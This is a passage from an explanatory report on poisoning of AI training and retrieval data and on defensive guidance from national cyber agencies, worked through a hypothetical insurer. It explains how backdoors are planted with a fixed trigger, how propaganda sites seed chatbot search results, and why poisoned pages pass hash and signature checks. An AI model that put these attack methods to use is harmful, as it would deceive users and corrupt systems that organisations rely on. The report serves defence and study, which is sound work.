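Counting repeated claims also doesn't show where a chatbot got them. The Pravda sites copy other outlets, so a chatbot that repeats one of their stories may have got it directly from Russian state media. A link to a Pravda page is better evidence that the network itself had an effect.

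### Training data or live search?

A false claim could reach a chatbot's answer through its training data or through a web search at the time of the question. Accounts of the Pravda network often mix up these two routes. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's incident tracker entry *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that the network's content enters the training data of major chatbots. The entry relies on NewsGuard's audit, in which Sadeghi and Blachez made the weaker claim that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data".

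There is good evidence that chatbots find Pravda pages through search. A chatbot that links to one of these pages has most likely found it that way, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, also found popular chatbots citing the network's domains. The evidence that the pages have entered training data is indirect. The network has many sites, which crawlers can copy like any others, but AI companies disclose little about where their datasets come from, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*.

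The two audits' headline percentages don show whether a chatbot picked up false stories in training or through web search. An auditor could test for this by switching off web search and asking about stories from before the training data ended. If the chatbot more often endorsed false stories that the network had carried than similar ones that the network had ignored, training would be a likely cause. A story that first appeared after the training data ended could only have come from search.

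The answer also determines whether removing the network's domains from search results would be enough. On present evidence, the Pravda network has poisoned retrieval with a visible effect, but it has not been shown to have poisoned training data.

### Artists and activists

Some people poison data openly. Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets artists change their pictures in ways that viewers barely notice. A model that trains on enough altered pictures of dogs may learn to draw a cat when asked for a dog. The researchers wanted to make it costly for developers to use artists' work without permission.

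By 2026 the idea had spread well beyond artists. In August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. The article treats the campaign as both a protest and a security concern, and warns of collateral damage.

No one appears to have published a measurement of harm to a deployed model from either Nightshade or the 2026 campaigns. That may be partly because the campaigns are poorly designed to cause such harm. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to poison a model because they all paired the same trigger with the same response. If a thousand protesters each post different nonsense, the model trains on a thousand unrelated claims, each competing with whatever true text exists on the subject. The protesters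 also announce what they are doing, which helps developers filter it out, and developers can go back to data collected before the campaign began.

A group that agreed on one trigger and one response would pose a more serious risk, because anyone who learned the trigger could use it. A chatbot that searches the web could also repeat the nonsense the same day, which would mislead its users rather than the company the protesters object to.

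### The Australian case study

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply-chain guidance contains a two-sentence case study on organisations affected by data poisoning. According to the case study, joint reporting "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data", and other research from 2025 found that several organisations had been victims. The case study doesn't name an organisation, an attacker or an incident.

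The joint reporting is almost certainly *AI Data Security* (2025), a sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with the Australian agency and four others. The October 2025 version of the supply-chain guidance (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) elsewhere refers to the sheet as its "joint AI data security publication".

The sheet says that malicious actors "employ data poisoning to corrupt the learning process" in a general description of types of attack, alongside adversarial examples and the extraction of training data, and no case follows. Its most specific passages describe what an attacker could do. It calls split-view and frontrunning poisoning "viable threats" based on research by Carlini and colleagues, who did not poison anybody's dataset.

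"Confirmed" is therefore too strong a word for what the sheet contains. The agencies may know of cases they can't publish, and they probably have classified reporting on the subject, but readers can't check this. The Australian agency helped write the sheet, so citing that agency adds no independent confirmation.

The second claim has changed since it first appeared. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that "around 25%" of organisations had been victims, and in the March 2026 revision this became "several organisations". The agency's list of significant changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), doesn't mention this change. It may not reflect doubt about this figure in particular, because the same revision also replaced the percentages in a case study on data leaks, where 65% became "the majority" and 13% became "several".

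The new wording, "several organisations", is arguably more misleading than the old "around 25%", because it sounds like a handful of investigated incidents rather than a survey result.

### The survey behind the figure

The 25% figure probably comes from a survey that IO (formerly ISMS.online) announced on 17 September 2025, a month before the guidance came out (IO, 2025). The press release gave a headline figure of one in four organisations, and the exact result was 26%. This attribution is an inference from the close match in timing, subject and number.

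IO paid the market-research firm Censuswide to carry out the survey between 23 July and 7 August 2025. The sample was 3,001 people who work in information security, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US (Muncaster, 2025, *The state of information security report 2025*). Respondents selected the kinds of security incident, if any, that their business had experienced over the past year. The table shows the main answers.

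| Type of incident | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Data breach | 31% |
| Phishing | 30% |
| Malware infection | 29% |
| Cloud breach | 27% |
| AI data poisoning | 26% |
| Social engineering | 21% |
| Deepfake-powered attack | 20% |
| Ransomware | 19% |

On these figures, about 780 of the organisations had suffered data poisoning in a single year and about 570 had suffered ransomware. That is very hard to believe. Victims of ransomware see a locked screen and a demand for money, while a competent poisoner tries to leave no sign. A company also has to train a model or run a retrieval system before anyone can poison its data.

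The printed question doesn't define data poisoning. IO's press release describes it as hackers corrupting training data to plant backdoors, sabotage performance or manipulate outcomes, but a respondent could have been thinking of a prompt injection, a failed attempt, or bad records that nobody planted. In the trade press, Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reported that these firms had suffered an attack, without mentioning this uncertainty.

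Other answers in the survey are also a reason for caution. Muncaster reports that 71% of respondents said their business had been fined in the previous year for a data breach or a violation of data-protection rules, which would be an extraordinarily high rate of enforcement. And 86% felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning, a problem that researchers with full access to a model still struggle with.

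The press release recommends adopting ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and IO sells a platform that helps companies comply with it and other security standards. This commercial interest doesn't make the survey's number wrong, but no independent evidence supports it. The survey is reasonable evidence that many security staff believe something like poisoning has happened to them, but very weak evidence of how often it has happened.

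### Why a lack of cases proves little

Even if the survey exaggerates, poisoning may be more common than the short list of documented cases suggests, because victims may not know they have been hit. *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, covers AI-powered attacks in general, many of which are easier to notice than a poisoned record. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, cites the US intelligence research agency IARPA as saying that backdoors are particularly difficult because the system behaves correctly until the attacker triggers them.

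Carlini and colleagues could search two datasets for past split-view attacks because the datasets were public, and they found only a domain speculator. Nobody outside a commercial developer can run the same search on its training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that even with access, poisoning is hard to find in large and complex datasets, especially if the data was compromised at its source.

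An organisation that finds poisoned data may not disclose it. Breach-notification laws mostly concern personal information, and a false web page in a training set doesn't expose any. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes sharing AI threat information among government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but that doesn't by itself create a public record. Many operators would also never confirm that their data had been poisoned. If the insurer's classifier began to pass bad claims, and retraining on cleaner data fixed it, the insurer would probably record the problem as drift.

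The absence of a documented backdoor is only weak evidence that there are none. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have planted 20 working backdoors and that each independently has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none has become public is then 0.95^20, or about 36%.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to attacks with obvious effects. If somebody had badly damaged a popular chatbot by poisoning its training data, millions of users would have seen the result, as they did with Tay, and the developer would have found it much harder to hide. The lack of such a case is fair evidence that crude sabotage of large commercial models is rare or doesn't work. That evidence doesn't extend to an insurer with one fraud classifier and a few hundred garages, because it has no outside users to notice a problem.

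## What do the national cyber agencies recommend?

Between November 2023 and May 2026, national cyber agencies published six documents that deal with poisoning, drift or suppliers, without waiting for a confirmed backdoor in a commercial model. The agencies wrote them for different groups of readers, and the insurer belongs to several of these groups because it trains one of its systems itself and downloaded the model for the other.

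### Six documents in two and a half years

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led work on *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists signatories from 18 countries.

The guidelines, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) also publishes, put most of the responsibility on providers, the companies that build an AI system or assemble one from other people's parts. Users usually can't see enough of a system, or don't know enough, to judge its risks. Providers should make the safest settings the default and tell customers about any risk they can't remove. They should publish hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends. They should treat other people's models as untrusted code and check user feedback before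 a model learns from it.

Two months later the Australian Signals Directorate published *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* for users of AI systems. It worked with 14 agencies from ten other countries, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The guidance is intended for medium businesses to large organisations, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024).

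Most of the advice is phrased as questions for an organisation to ask itself. One is how it will back up its model and training data, so that it can restore a clean copy and retrain after a poisoning attack. The insurer would need a backup older than the attack. If garages had been inflating their bills for a year, every backup from that year would contain some poisoned data. Another question is whether the organisation runs regular health checks for drift. The agencies suggest countering drift by adding data from normal use to the training set. They don't mention there that an attacker may have supplied some of that data, though they warn about manipulated feedback elsewhere in the document.

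*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, is for a narrower audience, organisations that run somebody else's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud. In its press release, the NSA (2024) named defence contractors and owners of national security systems. The insurer is neither, but its assistant is the kind of system the guidance covers.

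These agencies advise operators to ask the system's developer for a threat model and to examine the list of data sources behind any model that others trained. Operators should inspect a downloaded model in a separate secure zone before it runs on the company network, and require two people to authorise access to the weights. They should repeat the full evaluation for each new version of the model, and be able to return quickly to the last good version. The insurer could do most of this alone, but it is unlikely to get a threat model if the developer is a stranger who uploaded the model.

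The AI Data Security sheet followed in May 2025, and the Australian supply-chain guidance in October. The latest document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It briefly describes data poisoning as one of several ways to manipulate an agent, and gives more space to what a compromised component could do. In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

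The agencies recommend measures including a registry of trusted third-party components, a list of approved tools and versions, and human approval for high-stakes actions. They also recommend a standard format for tool descriptions, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Their broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. However, the introduction to the same document says agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, so some of its intended readers probably already use them for higher-risk tasks.

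| Document | Countries or agencies that signed | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI development guidelines, November 2023 | UK, US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea | Providers of AI systems |
| *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, January 2024 | Australia, US, UK, Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore, Sweden | Organisations that use AI, whether they host it or not |
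| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, April 2024 | US (NSA, CISA, FBI), Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | Organisations running externally developed systems |
| AI Data Security sheet, May 2025 | US (NSA, CISA, FBI), Australia, New Zealand, UK | Organisations using AI in daily operations, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and critical infrastructure |
| ASD supply-chain guidance, October 2025, revised March 2026 | Australia; since March 2026 also Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US (NSA) | Organisations that develop or deploy AI, including those buying it |
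| Guidance on AI agents, May 2026 | Australia, US (CISA, NSA), Canada, New Zealand, UK | Government, critical infrastructure and industry |

Australia, New Zealand, the UK and the NSA signed all six documents. Agreement between the documents therefore mostly reflects shared authorship and doesn't amount to six separate endorsements of a measure.

### The ten practices in the AI Data Security sheet

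The sheet opens its advice with ten numbered practices for protecting data throughout the life of an AI system.

First, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to take data from authoritative sources where possible, and to log where it came from and how it moves through the system, in a form nobody can overwrite. The insurer would log the garage, the labeller and the date for each claim in its training set.

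Under practices two and three, organisations protect data integrity by hashing data in storage and in transit, and by signing the original dataset and each later revision. The agencies want them to sign fine-tuning data and human feedback as well as the first training set. They recommend signature methods designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day forge some of the signatures in use now.

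The next four practices protect data from people who shouldn't reach it:

- Practice four is to use trusted infrastructure built on "Zero Trust" principles, under which a user or machine doesn't gain access merely by being inside the company network. Sensitive processing should take place in secure enclaves, areas isolated from other programs.
- Practice five is to classify data by sensitivity and control access accordingly. An AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so a summary of a confidential medical letter would be as confidential as the letter.
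- Practice six is to encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
- Practice seven is to keep it on storage devices that meet a US government standard for encryption hardware and software.

Practice eight covers privacy techniques. Masking replaces real details with realistic false ones. Differential privacy adds controlled random noise, which limits what anyone can learn about one person but may reduce accuracy. Federated learning trains a model across several organisations without pooling their records. If the insurer trained a model this way with its competitors, it could learn from fraud cases in their records without seeing their customers' names. But it couldn't inspect those records for poisoned data, a drawback the agencies don't discuss.

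The last two practices are to erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them, and to keep reassessing the risks to data.

Most of the ten practices keep data secret or prevent unauthorised changes. They do much less to stop bad data that arrives through an authorised channel. If a garage submits an inflated invoice and a contractor labels it honest, the insurer can encrypt, sign and store the record exactly as the agencies advise and still train a model on the wrong label. Drift doesn't appear in the ten practices.

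Against poisoning, the agencies recommend looking for anomalies before training, sanitising the data before every run that changes the model's parameters, carrying out regular audits and removing duplicates. Sanitising here means filtering, sampling and normalising the data to reduce noise, outliers and suspected poisoned data.

The agencies also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples if there are only a few of them. Souly and colleagues undermined this advice for backdoors five months later, when they found that the amount of clean text made almost no difference. Adding accurate data may still help against false facts.

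### The Australian data measures and the March 2026 revision

The supply-chain guidance covers models, software, hardware and services as well as data. For data, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends eight measures:

- a standard, documented method for collecting or generating data;
- quarantine and testing of external data;
- review and preprocessing, to correct problems such as missing features, duplicates and uneven samples;
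- sanitisation;
- trusted sources;
- hashes, signatures and, as they mature, fuller records of provenance and lineage;
- ensembles, meaning several models trained on different data for the same problem;
- obfuscation, which removes or disguises sensitive details so that a leak does less damage.

Ensembles can help locate a bad data source as well as reduce its influence. The insurer could train three classifiers, each leaving out a different labelling contractor's records. If the one trained without contractor A flagged many more claims from a particular garage than the other two, A's labels would be worth checking. But the insurer would have to train and maintain three systems, and the agency accepts that ensembles may be impractical where the risk is low.

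The main data measure added in March 2026 is quarantine and testing. An organisation puts external data on dedicated, isolated machines and runs automated tests for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. It moves the data to internal systems only after the tests confirm a basic level of security.

Quarantining a contractor's file can contain the damage from malware even when the tests miss it. A false label, however, does harm only once the insurer releases it for training, so quarantine protects against poisoned records only if the tests catch them or somebody reports a problem before then.

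The Australian Signals Directorate lists three other new sections in the revision. One covers assessments of supply-chain integrity, including who owns a supplier and whether that could change. Another contains advice to revise risk management for AI, with threat modelling and an incident response plan for the AI supply chain. The third covers performance testing, at the start and then periodically, to check that a model still behaves as expected.

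The March version also makes smaller changes to the October 2025 text from the Australian Signals Directorate. It now advises organisations to require an AI bill of materials, keep a registry of approved model versions, and favour real data over generated data, which can introduce bias. The October version described scanners for malware hidden in model weights as "proven effective" against some methods. The March version drops that claim and advises users to assess such tools themselves. That is an improvement, although few buyers have the skills to do so.

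The revision is also aimed more directly at buyers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* says organisations should use the risks and measures when deciding what to ask and require of their vendors.

### Which measures address which risks

The table combines advice from all six documents. The agencies often list a measure under one risk although it also affects others, so some entries are judgements. A "developer" is anyone who trains or fine-tunes the model, and a "buyer" is anyone who uses a model or system that someone else trained, even if it was free.

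| Measure | Poisoning | Drift | Supplier compromise | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources and provenance records | Reduces exposure, helps trace bad data | Helps find the cause | Reduces exposure | Developer; buyer for its own data and choice of supplier |
| Hashes and signatures | Reveal changes made after signing | No | Reveal altered files | Developer publishes, buyer checks |
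| Access controls and secure storage | Hinder intruders and some insiders | No | Limit a supplier's access | Both |
| Quarantine and testing of external data | Yes, if the tests detect it | May catch faults such as changed units | Yes | Whoever takes in the data |
| Sanitisation and anomaly detection | Yes, for unusual records | May catch pipeline faults | Only for data | Mainly developer |
| Ensembles | Yes, if the poison affects a minority of models | Partly | Yes, if the models have different suppliers | Mainly developer |
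| Performance tests and monitoring | Partly; may miss a backdoor | Yes | Partly | Both |
| Retraining on current data | May admit more poison | Yes | No | Developer |
| Weights-only formats and isolated inspection of models | No protection from altered weights | No | Prevent or contain malicious code | Developer; buyer that runs the model itself |
| Bills of materials and model registries | Help find affected systems | Help identify outdated versions | Yes | Developer supplies the list, buyer requires it |
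| Certification and contract terms | Indirectly | Only if they cover performance | Yes | Buyer requires, supplier agrees |
| Least privilege and human approval | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Whoever operates the system |
| Backups and rollback | Help recovery if a clean copy exists | Only if an update caused the problem | Help recovery | Whoever holds the model or data |

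Encryption, masking and secure deletion are missing from the table because they mainly protect confidentiality.

The insurer develops its own fraud classifier, so it can apply nearly every measure to it. Someone else developed the assistant's language model, and the insurer can't sanitise training data it has never seen. It can still inspect the model file, test the model and restrict what the assistant may do. If it switched to a hosted service, it could no longer inspect the file, but it could sign a contract with the supplier.

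### Where the documents differ

The AI Data Security sheet devotes one of its three main risk sections to drift, covering its causes, how to distinguish it from an attack, and how to remedy it. The supply-chain guidance mentions drift mainly as something that performance tests may reveal. An insurer that followed only the supply-chain guidance would test its classifier from time to time, but would find little advice on comparing new claims with old ones or retraining on recent data.

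The agencies have also changed how they present drift. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the NSA and its partners told operators to watch for drift as a possible sign of compromise. A year later, in the sheet, they stressed the difference between drift and poisoning and suggested telling them apart by the speed of the change. The earlier advice is less precise but safer, because it gives operators a reason to investigate slow changes too.

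The sheet's advice on suppliers relies more on formal promises. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners urge organisations to consider requiring a certificate that a supplier's data or model is free from "known compromised data". The word "known" makes this much weaker, because a supplier that never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign. The agencies also ask curators of web-scale datasets to certify, as far as they are able, that a dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate at publication, but no curator could check several billion captioned images for accuracy.

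A certificate may still be worth having because it gives the buyer a claim against a supplier that hid a known problem, and the request may prompt the supplier to start looking for problems. The agencies would also like suppliers to show test results for their filtering, which would be better evidence than a signed certificate. They concede that filtering training data at web scale is still a research problem and that they can't yet prescribe precise methods.

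The supply-chain guidance instead gives buyers a key question for each main risk. The question for data poisoning is "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" Others cover biased data, saved model files, hidden malware, software dependencies and a third party's poor security, but none covers drift.

These questions partly address the problem, identified in the 2023 guidelines, that customers can't see inside the systems they use. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre doesn't describe a good answer. A vendor could reply that it uses only trusted sources, and the insurer would learn nothing useful. It would learn more by asking for things it can check, such as a list of data sources, the hash of the approved model, the results of the last security test and the date of the last retraining.

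Both documents warn about data from the web, but their advice for a small organisation differs. The sheet advises anyone who lacks the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it for now. The supply-chain guidance tells organisations to treat anything from the web as untrusted and sets out a quarantine procedure. The sheet's advice is more realistic for the insurer, which could build an isolated machine fairly easily but could hardly check millions of pages.

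The Australian agency also says that prevention is often more effective than detection for data risks. It cites no evidence, but the claim is plausible because poisoned records are hard to find in a large dataset. The NSA's 2024 document recommends assuming that an intruder may already be inside, so it puts more weight on detection and response. An organisation needs both prevention and detection. The preference for prevention doesn't apply to drift, because the insurer can't prevent hailstorms or changes in repair prices.

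### What is legally binding

All six documents are advisory. The Australian agency leaves organisations to prioritise measures according to their own risks. A buyer can make a measure binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, but the guidance does not legally require this.

Unlike the agencies' guidance, Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pretrained components (model poisoning). Developers of systems that keep learning after deployment must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. The article doesn't require hashes, quarantine or any other specific technique.

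These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The listed uses include pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but probably not a classifier that looks for fraud in car claims, so the insurer may never have to comply with Article 15 for that system.

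The UK government published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI issued a technical specification based on it that April. The code is voluntary, but a customer could require a supplier to meet the ETSI specification. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers readers to the 2023 guidelines and the EU AI Act, among other sources.

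Figures on how many organisations follow the agencies' advice are hard to find. Carlini and colleagues' count of datasets with hashes and the survey of monitoring in US hospitals each cover only one recommended measure. Both predate the AI Data Security sheet, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's behaviour.

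## What can hashes, signatures and lineage records prove?

Much of the agencies' advice on data concerns evidence of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. Nobody has to examine the file's contents to produce this evidence, so the evidence can be sound even when the dataset is heavily poisoned.

### What each tool establishes

SHA-256, a common method of computing hashes, gives the word "hello" a hash that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. But anyone who replaces a file can also compute a hash of the new one. If the insurer downloads a dataset and its hash from a website where a hacker has replaced both, the two will match.

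A digital signature fixes this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and the insurer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, but not that they inspected its contents. The insurer also has to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can validly sign his own file. Sigstore makes free signing tools, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a command for checking models that requires the user to enter the publisher's claimed identity.

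An append-only ledger fixes the order of changes, because each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the insurer's ledger has entries for a batch of claims on 3 March, the contractor's labels on 5 March, and corrections to 12 labels on 9 March. If an employee later rewrites the 5 March entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the 9 March entry. The employee could also recompute all the later entries to hide the change, so somebody else needs to keep a copy of the latest hash. Even then, the ledger can't show that an entry was true or reveal a change that nobody entered.

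The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend such a ledger in the AI Data Security sheet, but they also accept that organisations may need to delete old material. The insurer could keep a ledger and still delete a customer's records if the ledger held only hashes and descriptions. It could then add an entry for the deletion.

Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a photograph, video or other media file. They can include the file's claimed origin, the tools used to make it and any later edits. For the insurer, they might show that a certain phone took a picture of a dented door on 3 March and that somebody later cropped it, but not that the dent came from the accident in the claim. The phone would also sign a photograph of a printed photograph. The agencies acknowledge that this metadata can't establish whether content is true. A picture without credentials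 isn't suspicious in itself, since many honest claimants will send pictures that never had any.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the datasets, models and software that went into a system. Its accuracy depends on whoever wrote it, even if it is signed.

### One dataset, from crawl to cleaned copy

Suppose the insurer wants to fine-tune its assistant on a public collection of one million web pages about car repair. Before the crawl, an attacker posted 250 pages that plant a backdoor. Later, a different attacker breaks into a mirror, a site that hosts a copy of the collection to share the download traffic, and adds 40 more.

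| Step | What happens | What the checks show |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | The crawler copies the pages, including the 250 planted ones | Nothing, because no approved original exists |
| Curator | The curator hashes the collection and signs the hash | The curator vouched for this version |
| Mirror | The intruder adds 40 pages | The file doesn't match the signed hash, so the insurer rejects it |
| Buyer | The insurer downloads the collection again, from the curator | Hash and signature are both valid, and the 250 pages are still there |
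| Cleaned copy | The insurer removes 120,000 duplicate pages | The curator's hash no longer matches, although nobody has done anything wrong |

The mirror's 40 pages never reach the training set, while the 250 pages from the crawl pass every check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply-chain guidance warns that verification only compares data with its source and doesn't cover modifications made before publication. The warning is a single sentence, but it deserves more attention because planting web pages and editing Wikipedia before a snapshot are both attacks of this kind. The curator's hashes do catch split-view poisoning, in which the content changes after the curator has seen it.

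The cleaned copy needs its own record. If the curator published a separate hash for each page, the insurer could show that all 880,000 remaining pages still match the originals, and would only have to explain the missing ones. This doesn't work if the cleaning also changed the text, for example by correcting spelling. The AI Data Security sheet advises organisations to store each lasting change as a new entry and document it. The insurer should also keep the original and the cleaning program, so that someone else can rerun the program and compare the results.

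### Signing one model file and running another

Signing models became easier in April 2025, when *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing and verifying models of any format or size. The tool is a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that considers signing especially important because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. That July, *From Model to Trust* (SciPy, 2025), a conference talk, presented an extension of the method to datasets.

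Industry is still working out how to use signatures throughout a model's life. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts*, approved in September 2025, describes its aim as building towards tamper-proof records. Size is one obstacle. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that models can exceed a terabyte and that checking them at every stage on ordinary processors is impractically slow, so it proposes hashing them on graphics processors. *Sentry* (2025) also focuses on computing hashes at this scale, for datasets as well as models.

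Every change to a model also requires a new hash and signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studied quantisation, a very common change that stores a model's weights less precisely so that it can run on cheaper computers. The developer signs the full-precision model, but many people run a quantised copy that a third party made.

That third party can sign the copy, but the signature proves only who made it. A dishonest third party could add a backdoor during conversion and sign the result. To check whether the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the hashes.

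Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories of these copies on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion exactly. One reason is that the file format has no field for the build environment, which includes the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings. Differences in the build environment can cause tiny rounding differences that change the stored weights.

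The researchers then tried to recreate published files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any file of the main type they tested. Once they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. Those seven copies were faithful, but an ordinary user couldn't have confirmed it. Liu and Tsai also found a non-default compiler setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

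The Australian guidance recommends this kind of check under the name "reproducible builds". Developers release a model's components and instructions, and users build the model themselves and compare checksums. This practice is much further along in ordinary software. After a decade of work, regular tests could reproduce over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux. But a match doesn't show that the original was safe, because converting a malicious signed model without tampering will produce the same malicious copy every time.

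### How provenance records fail

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, carried out an early audit of the documentation for more than 1,800 text datasets. According to MIT News, more than 70% of the datasets had "unspecified" licences that left out much of the information. The researchers cut that share to about 30% by working backwards through the sources. Much of the missing information therefore existed, but few buyers had the resources to search for it. A licence can't be used to tell whether a dataset has been poisoned, but it is one of the easiest things to record, so a missing one is a reason to doubt the rest of the documentation.

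Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic AIBOM generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Only 39% of the AIBOMs named a dataset. Nearly all contained a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had a meaningful one rather than placeholder text.

The AIBOMs scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, but 20 of those points come from basic fields that were present every time. The lowest score was 46.6, so an insurer that required at least 45 would have accepted every model in the study. The generator may have caused some of the gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty for all 97,940 models, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear.

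Records that somebody has filled in can still be incomplete, wrong or altered. If a mileage column has no unit, readers may confuse miles with kilometres, as described earlier. The AI Data Security sheet suggests filling gaps in metadata from reference data, but the insurer should mark these entries as inferred so that later readers don't mistake a guess for a fact. Attackers can alter metadata, for example by changing a page's source from "web forum" to "licensed repair guide". A signature on the text alone would not reveal this change, so the publisher has to sign the text and metadata together.

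Links also stop working. Carlini and colleagues' figures show that about one in eight images in the CC-3M collection had gone offline within five years. If the insurer became suspicious of one of these records, it would have the source's address but could no longer view the image there.

Upstream models are harder to trace. A dataset may contain captions or labels from a model that nobody named, and developers can merge several models into one. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) note that merging and extensive retraining make a model's lineage difficult to document precisely. They add that a dataset's current holder may not know how earlier holders processed it.

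An edit can go unrecorded inside the insurer too. If an employee corrects some labels in a spreadsheet, saves over the old file and signs the new one, the signature will be valid even though nothing records the correction. Friedman and Leiserson recommend recording gaps explicitly as "known unknowns". This is better than leaving a field blank, because a blank could also mean that nobody tried to find out.

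### Bills of materials for AI

AIBOMs have technical formats but no agreed minimum content. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, can now describe models and datasets, including their lineage. Friedman and Leiserson say companies already sell tools that produce AIBOMs, though practical use is at an early stage.

Governments have started to define what a software bill of materials for AI should contain. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025) set out the idea in June 2025. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of about 50 fields in seven groups. The dataset fields include a hash, the origin of the data, how it was collected and labelled, and any dataset it derives from. Unlike models, datasets have no separate fields for a version and a date, so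 if a curator updated a collection under the same name, a buyer would have to tell the versions apart by hash or identifier.

The G7 calls these fields "minimum elements" but also says they aren't mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson rightly object that an optional list can't serve as a baseline, and that some fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from several countries published that July, doesn't resolve these objections, because its elements apply to all software and the version on the Australian Signals Directorate's website says only that AI systems may need more.

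The Australian supply-chain guidance tells organisations to require an AIBOM, but a supplier could comply with a nearly empty one. The insurer should therefore name the required fields in the contract, including at least dataset names and versions, hashes, the model the supplier started from, and anything the supplier doesn't know.

Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, according to Friedman and Leiserson, so the fields that record them will often be empty for the most widely used models.

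### What a supplier can truthfully certify

The Australian guidance describes using trusted sources as a simple but effective way to reduce the risk of poisoning. This advice is most convincing when the publisher controls the content. The company behind a licensed repair guide employs editors, and the insurer can complain to it about a wrong labour time. The curator of a web collection may be just as honest, but has not read most of the pages. Wikipedia is also reputable, but a snapshot of it can include an edit that a stranger made minutes earlier. The insurer should ask who can change a source's content as well as who publishes it.

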